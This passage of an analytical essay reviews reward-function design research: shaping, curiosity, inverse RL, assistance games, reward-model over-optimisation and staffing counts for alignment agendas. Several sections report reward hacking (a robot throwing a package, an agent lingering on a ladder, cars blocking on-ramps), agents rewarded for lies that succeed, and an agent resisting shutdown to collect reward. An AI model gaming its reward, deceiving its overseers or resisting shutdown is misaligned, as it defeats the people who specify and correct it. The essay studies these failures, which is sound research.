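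A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food sat in closed boxes and escaped soon after a box opened, so the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions in that version made having a box half open slightly less unpleasant than the agent's usual hungry state. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived, while agents with a reward based on fitness only began to learn the skill then.

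Engineers usually write curiosity rewards by hand, as bonuses on top of the task reward. As Bahrpeyma notes, such bonuses are not naturally potential-based, and researchers have used them widely even though they can change the optimal policy. One method published in 2024 fixes this by using the agent's expected future curiosity reward as a potential. Curiosity rewards are non-behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, so researchers have practical experience with rewards that depend on the agent's internal state, but they gained it by making agents explore in order to learn faster.

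In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis asked when it helps to give an agent goals that differ from its designer's. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer cared only about the number of worms eaten. A bird that could plan just a few steps ahead often saw no worm within reach and moved at random. It ate more when it was also rewarded for actions it had not taken recently, which kept it exploring systematically. The benefit was greatest at intermediate planning depths and disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

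In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could not see a worm until they were on the same square. When it was rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing, less than a bird moving at random. The best reward function the researchers found put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, and with it the bird ate about 0.075 worms per step. A bird with a perfect memory of where it had looked ate 0.115.

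Sorg and his co-authors conjecture that the advantage of a separate internal reward vanishes for an agent without limits on its computation. If they are right, much of what reward design now contributes will matter less as agents improve, because hints, bonuses and artificial curiosity make up for weaknesses that a very capable agent would not have. Such an agent would still need the designer's objective, which the researchers supplied at the start of these experiments.

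### The score that everyone assumes

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation, gave this line of work its name. The newest formal version is in Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. A designer has an instruction I, such as "push the package gently to the target", an environment E, and a learning algorithm L that turns a reward function R into a trained policy. A score S measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The reward design problem is to find

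R* = the R that maximises S(L(E, R), I)

This definition has the merit of judging a reward function by what training produces from it, which is the standard Byrnes would want, and of allowing that the best reward may look nothing like the instruction. But Lee and colleagues assume that S is fixed before the search begins, just as Singh, Lewis and Barto assumed a fitness function. That is reasonable for worms and packages, since a person or a short program can check whether the worm has gone or the package has arrived.

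If a designer instead wanted an R that produces an agent which cares about people, the search would need an S that ranks agents by how much they care. An S based on behaviour would give the same score to an agent that cares and to one that acts kindly whenever kindness is likely to be rewarded, if they behaved the same in every test. Until somebody finds a way to measure caring, the formal problem doesn't clearly state what Byrnes is looking for. The search also works by training an agent on each candidate R and discarding the failures. That is easy when the agent is a simulated bird, but an agent capable enough to cause lasting harm might be harder to discard.

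### How engineers choose rewards today

Most working engineers do not search this way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the full reward function, usually by writing to the authors.

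They then applied eight sanity checks. Four can establish that a reward function is faulty: whether it contains unsafe shaping, whether it ranks outcomes differently from people, whether it tolerates too much risk, and whether it encourages a trained agent's bad habits. The other four give warnings about missing considerations, double counting, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

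The check on risk finds the odds at which a reward function gives two choices the same expected reward. In the earlier driving example, driving and staying parked are equal when one trip in six ends in a crash.

Most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the first three checks. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. These papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. The standard textbooks on AI and on RL both recommend rewarding the outcomes one wants rather than one's ideas about how to get them.

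Knox and his co-authors also counted how much of Sutton and Barto's textbook covers designing a reward when no measure of performance is already available. They found four paragraphs, so Byrnes's "few paragraphs" is accurate on that narrower count.

The sample covers one application and is five years old, and the authors only suspect that the flaws are as common elsewhere. But driving is a well-funded problem with obvious dangers, so one would expect people to design its rewards carefully. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched the driving literature for a comprehensive way to validate a reward function and found only these eight checks, some of which it called impractical to do by hand in a domain as complicated as driving. All of this work concerns how well a reward function captures its task. Knox and his co-authors also looked for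 research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the interests of the people it affects, but found none.

Experts often replace the true measure of a task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with a reward that gives more frequent feedback, and adjust this reward by hand until training goes well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study that observed experts designing rewards in conditions that imitated normal work. The study found evidence that the experts had overfitted the reward to their particular training set-up, so it could not be relied on as a description of the task.

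They also found that experts typically assign rewards by judging how good each action is in each state. An RL algorithm, however, maximises the total reward over time, so judgements that are reasonable individually can produce the wrong behaviour. In the example of the bonus for moving from A to B, that move gets 1 because it is towards the goal, moving back gets 0 because it achieves nothing, and reaching the goal gets 4 because it is the best outcome. The agent never reaches the goal because it collects more reward by moving back and forth between A and B.

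### Reward functions that language models write

Since 2023, engineers have been able to hand some of this trial and error to a language model. The best-known early system is NVIDIA's Eureka, which gives the model the source code of a simulated environment and asks for several reward functions. It trains an agent on each, keeps the best, and returns a summary of the training statistics so that the model can improve the code. With GPT-4 writing the code, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of the tasks tried. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem about potentials does not cover these systems, because they generally replace the task reward instead of adding to it.

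The Reward Design Agent that Lee and colleagues built at Meta adds visual feedback to this loop. GPT-5 divides the instruction into steps, such as walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it to a target, and writes candidate reward functions with a component for each step. A simulated robot trains on each candidate. GPT-5 then watches videos of the result, scores each step from 0 to 1, describes what went wrong and revises the code. The cycle runs five times.

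The researchers measured success with each benchmark's own test of whether the robot had achieved the goal. They measured alignment separately by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos from 1 to 5 on how well the behaviour followed the instruction. On 12 tabletop tasks, both Eureka and the new system easily beat human-written rewards, and only the new system learned to plug in a charger. The new system's average scores were 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success. On four tasks with a humanoid robot, the two systems succeeded about equally often, but the new one followed instructions better, while Eureka's robot got its package to the target by throwing it.

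The thrown package is a case of reward hacking that success rates alone would have hidden, and catching it is an advance in fidelity. Language models can also now write code from a sentence of English, which weakens Byrnes's complaint about proposals too vague to criticise. Models newer than GPT-5 should do this even better. It is harder to tell whether the code is any good, and these systems rely on a test somebody has already written or on a model that watches the agent behave. Neither method addresses why the robot pushes the package. A robot in a simulator also does not know that anyone is judging it, and it would not be safe to assume the same of a much more capable agent.

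In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) try to automate the scoring as well. Eureka needs a person to supply the measure of performance. Their system, LEARN-Opt, uses language models to derive the measure from a written description of the equipment and the objective, and then to rank the candidate rewards by it. In their experiments, it matched or beat Eureka while starting with less information. However, the typical candidate failed, so users have to run the search several times and keep the best result. S is still an assumption, now contained in the written objective and the model's understanding of it. This is workable for a control task where the words have a plain physical meaning.

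### From objectives to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts at an earlier stage, with a person who knows roughly what they want but has no training in RL. This designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. For instance, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time. Each fundamental objective then needs a measure, such as trip time in seconds, cost in dollars, or a passenger's satisfaction rating.

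This usually gives too many measurements, and many are redundant because one causes another. The designer draws a diagram of the causes, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for all the rest. The reward is a weighted sum of the measurements in that set.

To find the weights, the method asks the person to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose only time and money matter, and the person would rather save ten minutes than five dollars. That answer rules out every weighting that values a minute at less than 50 cents. The next choice might be between saving ten minutes and saving ten dollars. The algorithm chooses each question so that either answer removes a large share of the remaining weightings. Because the questions are invented, they never contradict the person's earlier answers. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number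 of measurements, and rises slowly with the precision required.

This method directly addresses the habits that Knox and Booth documented by replacing tuning by feel with a procedure that other people can inspect. Shi and Knox cover only the process and its theory, so it is not yet known how well the method works for non-experts. It also requires causal relations that someone can determine and a set of measurements that captures each objective. If no such measurements exist for an objective, Shi and Knox advise breaking it into more concrete parts or reconsidering it.

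When an agent could game a measurement, Shi and Knox recommend using several, chosen so that the agent can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted. That may well be possible for a route planner. Byrnes's snake pit argument is that, for a far more capable agent, a hundred signals can have no safe weighting. The two positions are compatible because Shi and Knox's method finds the weights that best express a person's preferences among the available measurements, whether or not any weighting is safe. The method makes the reward more faithful to a stated task, but it leaves open whether an agent trained on that reward would care about the passenger or the passenger's rating.

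### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) comes closer to the question of motives. It distinguishes what a person wants for its own sake from what they want only as a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. A reward function that does not separate means from ends gives some reward for the means as though they were ends.

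Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

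Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, the best possible result. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1, still only a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the mistaken reward, an agent that stays in that state earns 5 per step. An agent that keeps moving on earns only about 1.03 per step on average, because each visit to the goal requires another long wait in the common state. So the agent stays, and under the true reward it earns −1 per step forever, which is the worst any policy could do.

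This can happen when the environment keeps the agent from visiting the best states often but lets it linger in states that are valuable only for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues find the pattern in earlier experiments with Atari games, in which agents learned from a reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The reward model rewarded the agent for getting near the key, and the agent stood on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. Reward models fitted to human choices are prone to this error because people choose with the future in mind.

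The value of a state measures what it leads to. Under the 1999 theorem, a designer can safely use this value as a potential, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving. If the designer gives the value as an ordinary reward instead, the agent loses nothing on leaving and can collect it again and again. The hungry and thirsty agents showed that treating a means as an end can help or hurt. A small penalty for thirst helped them eat more, but too strong a preference for water made them eat less.

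The result has limits, which its authors acknowledge. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and its definition of confusion, an exact blend of reward and value, is probably too strict to fit real reward models. It also assumes an agent that maximises whatever reward it has, so strictly it concerns fidelity. But a designer of motives would also have to avoid the error it describes, and the paper applies it to shutdown. If people want an agent to switch itself off, and its reward function gives some credit for each step towards doing so, the agent may do best by staying on and repeating those steps. Alignment researchers have long worried that an agent would resist shutdown as a means to its other goals. Here, staying on earns reward directly, even though the designer was trying to reward shutting down.

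## Does learning rewards from people make a new field unnecessary?

Designers wrote the reward functions described so far or had language models write them, but other researchers try to learn the reward from the people an agent is meant to serve. A reader asked Byrnes how his proposal relates to this work, naming inverse reinforcement learning and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Byrnes replied that he counts all of it as reward function design, alongside shaping and curiosity, and that people should invent more such approaches.

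He added, less confidently, that he doubts these methods are a step forward on the problems that worry him. An agent that builds its own picture of the world would have to work out which part is a person and which part is what that person values. He suspects the most powerful learning algorithms would be incompatible with these methods. He also doubts that we would be much safer with an agent that learns what someone wants at the moment and then wants the same thing. If he is wrong, alignment researchers have already been building much of his proposed field under other names.

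### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to learn behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

A typical IRL program starts with a description of the environment and a record of what someone did. It proposes a reward function, predicts how a person with that reward would act, compares the prediction with the record, and adjusts the proposal. The prediction requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. A common one is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the person and β (beta) is higher for people who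 slip less. If β is 1 and someone takes tea rather than coffee three times in four, tea is worth about 1.1 more to them, because the odds are 3 to 1 and e to the power 1.1 is about 3.

Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since no action is better than another. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it might not find what the person wants.

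Occasional slips help because they reveal how close the other options come to the best one, whereas someone who never slips reveals only which option is best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) resolved the ambiguity for a class of agents that act partly at random, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes what remains of it. Under the assumption about slips, two reward functions that explain the same behaviour can differ only by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Neither change affects the ranking of policies in that environment, so with a complete record of behaviour and a correct assumption about slips, IRL recovers everything needed to rank them.

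### Separating goals from mistakes

The assumption is not correct, because people do not slip at random. They forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and fear losses more than they value gains. One might hope to learn a person's characteristic mistakes from the same record as their goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Consider two accounts of a chess player:

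- She wants to win, and she picks the moves that look best for winning.
- She wants to lose, and she picks the moves that look worst for losing.

Both accounts predict the same moves in every game. In Byrnes's Reversi example, reversing the sign of the reward changed everything the program did. Here the player's way of choosing is also reversed, so the two reversals cancel. Let p be the rule that turns a reward R into behaviour, and let −p be the rule that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Watching her for longer does not show which account is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

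Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot find the right account by preferring the simpler one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. They also argue that an account in which the player has no goal, and just makes these moves, is simpler than any realistic account of human goals and biases. This part of the argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody can define exactly. But choosing a language because it favours the right answer would be another way of supplying the answer.

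People can work out each other's goals, and they often agree on who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and that designers will have to build such assumptions into their systems however much data they collect.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

A designer will get some of these assumptions slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate studied how much this matters. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor that differs from the person's own. Even if the difference is tiny, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and two rewards that far apart have little in common. The same is true of any error about how the environment responds to actions,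 but errors of any size about β do no harm.

The earlier example of places A and B and a goal G shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 heads for G, which is worth 4. Potential-based bonuses with a potential of −1,000 at B would leave the person's behaviour unchanged, so nobody can tell from the behaviour whether their reward contains such bonuses. If it does, moving from A to B gives −900 and moving back gives +1,000. At 0.9 these cancel, because the second reward comes one step later and is discounted to 900. At 0.91 it is discounted to 910, so every circle gives a net reward of 10. Circling forever is then worth about 58 and going to G about 14, so an agent that adopted this reward and discounted at 0.91 would never reach G.

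This is a worst case. A potential of −1,000 is unlikely in a task worth 4, and a learner could rule out such rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still one of the candidates. They have shown that IRL lacks a guarantee, but not that it usually fails.

### Agents that are unsure of the goal

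A robot that learns someone's reward and adopts it as its own has another problem. If it watches a person get coffee every morning, it may learn to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to argue for a different arrangement, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the agent's action a_R and the person's preferences θ (theta). Only the person knows θ. The agent starts with a range of possible values for θ, narrows it by watching what the person does, and chooses the actions that seem best given the values that remain. This setup gives the agent a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach.

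Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that an expert who acts as if alone is not, in general, the best teacher for a robot. In a version of their example, a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She can make two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, and the robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each instead, she loses two cents, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth $50.

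Assistance games are directly relevant to Byrnes's example of lying. An agent trained on people's approval gains from every lie that succeeds, but an agent in an assistance game gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on θ and not on what the person believes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give this as a reason to prefer assistance games to RL from human feedback, and they were the first to make assistance games work at scale.

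Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the person can see the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each wrong one. A standard RL algorithm learned to build almost nothing, since most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward. The researchers instead extended AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the design and the person's next action, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan.

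Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best joint strategy exactly is intractable in general, and proposes learning methods for a narrower class of games about communication.

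The assistant isn't shown the design, but the training program uses it to compute the reward. For Byrnes's purposes, the question is what would replace the design when the goal is human welfare. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a large collection of written tasks, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was completed. Fooling the user would then earn no reward, but the judge would be a trained model, which Byrnes expects a strong agent to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be less incentive to deceive.

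Byrnes also mentions "the problem of fully updated deference". An agent in an assistance game accepts correction because it is unsure what the person wants, and it becomes less unsure as it learns. This is harmless if the person's true preferences are among the possibilities it started with, but otherwise the agent can become confident in a wrong reward and lose its reason to accept correction.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

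A designer can write a reward function and still have the agent infer the intended one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method in which the agent treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer meant. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on terrain with grass and dirt, but the robot later comes across lava.

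The robot assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the terrain she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are likely, given the one she wrote. Since there was no lava in training, a reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore considers both possible, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava. In grid-world tests, this approach did substantially better than taking the written reward literally.

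The same reasoning offers an answer to Byrnes's claim that penalising lies amounts to penalising detected lies. If every lie in training was detected, "never lie" and "never get caught lying" would have produced the same behaviour. An agent that reasoned like Alice's robot would consider that its designer may have meant either, and if it was cautious it would avoid lying altogether. But it would need a concept of lying that matches ours, which is Byrnes's point about finding human values in an unlabelled picture of the world. It would also need to care what its designer meant. Programmers wrote the inference and the caution into Alice's robot by hand, whereas the agents Byrnes worries about get their motives from training. At least one project at CHAI tried to scale the method up and found it hard to get working.

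### Reward models under pressure

In RL from human feedback, developers fit the reward model r to people's choices between two answers, y and y′, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and in its simplest form is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

This applies the earlier assumption about slips to a choice between two options. If their scores are equal, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An option whose score is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose score is higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

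In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model trains hard against a learned reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and fitted smaller ones to its choices. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then levelled off or fell. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows this, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) the gains shrink with each round.

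Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data helps. If M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the language model may move from its starting point, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Moving further than log M therefore brings no benefit and risks a decline. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M, which could mean going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The theory treats answer quality as independent draws from a bell curve, so it may not carry over to an agent whose actions build on each other. Still, the work supports Byrnes's expectation that strong optimisation will expose the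 flaws in a learned judge.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) looks for a safe amount of optimisation. Earlier researchers had defined an "unhackable" reward so strictly that only rescaled copies of the true reward qualified. This paper requires only that the reward correlate with the true one during ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. An agent that maximised average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

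Their remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from ordinary behaviour. If r is the correlation and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's situations and actions depart from the ordinary ones, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the measured gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

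In the traffic simulation, the best version of the penalty achieved 84 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have given. In a simulation of pandemic policy, it achieved only about a fifth. Without a penalty, both agents did far worse than ordinary behaviour. Byrnes objects that such penalties block new ideas. The formula partly supports his objection, because the guarantee weakens as the agent does things nobody has done before. A higher correlation allows the agent more freedom, so better reward models would still help.

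### Skalse's theory of reward learning

Joar Skalse wants to know in advance which of these methods can be trusted. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), he asks how similar two reward functions must be for it to be safe to maximise one in place of the other, which methods reliably learn a reward function that close to the intended one, and how well they work when their assumptions are false. He hopes for a "mathematical theory of outer alignment", where outer alignment means specifying correctly what an AI system should do.

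Some questions about reward functions already have exact answers. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, by moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing its average, or by positive rescaling. Skalse and his collaborators have also proved that a reward model can be very accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because optimisation takes the agent into situations the data did not cover. Skalse has also shown that ordinary reward functions usually cannot express objectives about what could happen, such as "you should always be able to reach state X". The requirement that people can always switch an agent off appears to be one of these objectives.

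Skalse says the agenda has proved very tractable although few people work on it. He thought researchers could have something like the full theory in one to three years with a bit more attention. That estimate did not allow for strong AI proof assistants, which now exist. His record supports the claim that the mathematics is tractable. But several of his main results show where reward learning loses its guarantees, and a complete theory might show that no method of this kind is good enough. Skalse accepts that possibility, and thinks a precise explanation of the failure would guide later work. He also says the agenda does not help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers specified, and that this may be the bigger problem.

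### From a learned reward to a motive

Byrnes discusses the same gap in the comments on *Reward Function Design*. Even if someone turned a perfect plan for an AGI's motives into code, using that code as a reward function would still risk goal misgeneralization, since the agent might learn to want something else that had earned the same reward. Byrnes also asks why anyone with such code would train on it instead of putting it directly into the part of the agent that makes plans.

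Alice's robot works roughly that way, since it plans directly with the rewards it has inferred. Inverse reward design and assistance games are therefore more relevant to Byrnes's problem than his doubts suggest. They offer a way to build an agent that treats its reward as an uncertain guess about what people want, and he has no worked-out alternative. They also weaken his premise that nobody knows of anything better than the obvious reward functions, because an agent that gains nothing by fooling its user is better than one trained on approval.

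These methods mainly provide a way to obtain a reward without writing out everything people care about. A capable agent would still have to maximise that reward, and the work on over-optimisation suggests that it would find the places where the reward is wrong. Reward learning therefore does not make the research Byrnes wants unnecessary, but much of that research would have to start from it. The largest missing piece is a way to train a very capable agent to keep treating the learned reward as a guess, even when it could score higher by exploiting its errors.

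## How many people work on it, compared with interpretability and oversight?

Byrnes says almost nobody is looking for a reward function that would make a very capable agent care about people. But dozens of researchers have worked on reward shaping, inverse reinforcement learning and reward models, and AI companies employ hundreds more people to train their models. How neglected the problem looks depends on which of these people are counted as working on it.

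### What a head count can show

The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a formula for comparing causes:

value of one more person = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good that would come from solving a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more person brings, which is 1/N if N people already work on it. If two problems are equally important and tractable, but ten people work on one and a hundred on the other, a newcomer would do ten times as much good by joining the smaller group, because they would increase its effort by 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

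A serious criticism of this use of 1/N is that it assumes each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem, whether the group grows from 2 people to 4 or from 200 to 400. Progress then rises with the logarithm of N, so the value of one more person is proportional to 1/N. This gives the first person to work on a problem infinite value, which cannot be right. A new subject may need simulators, engineers and a stock of shared results before anyone gets far, so the twentieth person may add more than the fourth. Researchers may also have stayed away because they saw no way to begin, so a low N can be a sign of low tractability. Byrnes's proposal is open to this criticism, since he thinks most of what the field needs has yet to be invented.

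### The Shallow Review

The most detailed public count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. It sorts a year's work, up to the end of November 2025, into about 70 research agendas. For many of them it also estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one. These are the entries closest to reward design, interpretability and oversight:

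| Agenda | Papers and posts | Full-time equivalents | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 6 | 1–5 | 3 |
| RL safety | 11 | 20–70 | 45 |
| Assistance games | 5 | no estimate | – |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 | 150 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | 75 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 10–100 | 55 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | 2–20 | 11 |
| AIs supervising the improvement of AIs | 8 | 1–10 | 5.5 |

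Byrnes's own agenda, brain-like AGI safety, is to work out how the brain's innate circuits produce social and moral instincts. RL safety covers reward learning, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Reverse engineering and sparse coding are branches of interpretability. Reverse engineers work out what computation each part of a network performs, while sparse coding researchers split the network's internal activity into features that correspond to recognisable concepts.

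The last three rows concern oversight. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The two agendas other than monitoring are small, and each has fewer people than RL safety. By this count, interpretability is far larger than reward design, but oversight may not be.

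The table does not include a much larger estimate from Arb Research, that the post-training teams at AI companies amount to more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense".

### How far to trust the numbers

The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. The *Methodology* describes in detail how they gathered papers but does not explain how they estimated staff numbers.

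They searched for preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They also included papers by about 120 safety researchers and posts from two online forums. A paper on rewards for self-driving cars might contain none of those terms, so the search probably undercounts people who design rewards outside the alignment community. Neither Knox nor Booth is among the nine people named under RL safety, although Arb Research warns that leaving somebody out is not strong evidence about their relevance.

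The categories also overlap on purpose. Byrnes appears under both brain-like AGI safety and RL safety. Two of the interpretability entries, "pragmatic" and "other", list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people. The fourteen interpretability entries add up to between 380 and 930 people, with a midpoint of about 660. Another estimate for 2025 put all of technical AI safety at about 600 people, so the sum must count many people more than once.

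A reader from AE Studio, a company whose research has its own entry, also reported that the links to its three papers worked but the titles were invented. A critique listed beside them did not exist, and its link was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors. Arb Research had used language models to filter and sort links, with people checking the results. The entry now has the correct titles. Outsiders can't check the staff estimates the way they can check these lists of papers.

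The figures are also a year old. Arb Research estimates that the field grows about 20 percent a year. If every agenda grew at that rate, the totals would be higher today but the ratios between them would be the same.

### From three people to five hundred

Reverse engineering, with a midpoint of 150 people, is a convenient benchmark. If reward design means only brain-like AGI safety, with 3 people, it is 50 times more neglected than reverse engineering (150/3). One more person would increase its workforce by 33 percent, compared with about 0.7 percent for reverse engineering. If reward design means RL safety, with 45 people, the ratio falls to about 3. If it includes all lab post-training, with 500 people, the ratio is 0.3, and reward design is more crowded than reverse engineering.

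These figures use the midpoints of wide ranges. If we use the ends of the ranges instead, the ratio runs from 20 to 200 under the narrow definition and from 1.4 to 10 for RL safety. The choice of definition still changes the ratio more than the uncertainty within either estimate does.

Neither of the two smaller definitions fits very well. The brain-like AGI safety list includes Andreas Stuhlmüller's essay *Against RL*. Judging by their titles, only about five of the eleven items under RL safety deal with choosing, learning or evaluating a reward, and Byrnes wrote two of those. The others include a method for asking for help before an irreversible step and a study of how a trained network plans, which Arb Research also lists under reverse engineering. If the people divide in the same proportion as the papers, about 20 of the 45 work on rewards, which would make the subject about 7 times more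 neglected than reverse engineering.

Byrnes defines the field broadly, to include reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, but when he calls it neglected he counts only work on what would make a very capable agent care about people. Singling out that question is reasonable, but the ratio of 50 compares it with a whole branch of interpretability, and almost any subject looks neglected if defined narrowly enough. A fairer comparison might be with a specific interpretability problem, such as finding out what a model believes when its output is false. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 40 people work on that, which brings the ratio down to about 10.

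The broadest definition has the opposite fault, because it includes post-training teams, who choose rewards every day but mostly to improve the behaviour of current language models. Arb Research summarises the case for relying on such work as a series of assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that models will struggle to deceive people without practice. Byrnes's problem may never become serious if these assumptions are true, but otherwise much of what the teams learn may not apply to the agents he has in mind.

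A better count would weight people by how much of their work carries over to Byrnes's question. If a tenth of the work of 500 post-training staff did, they would count as 50 full-time researchers, and the narrow count would rise from 3 to 53. Nobody has measured that fraction. If it were 1%, the count would be 8, and the problem would still be about 19 times more neglected than reverse engineering.

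### Is scalable oversight a kind of reward design?

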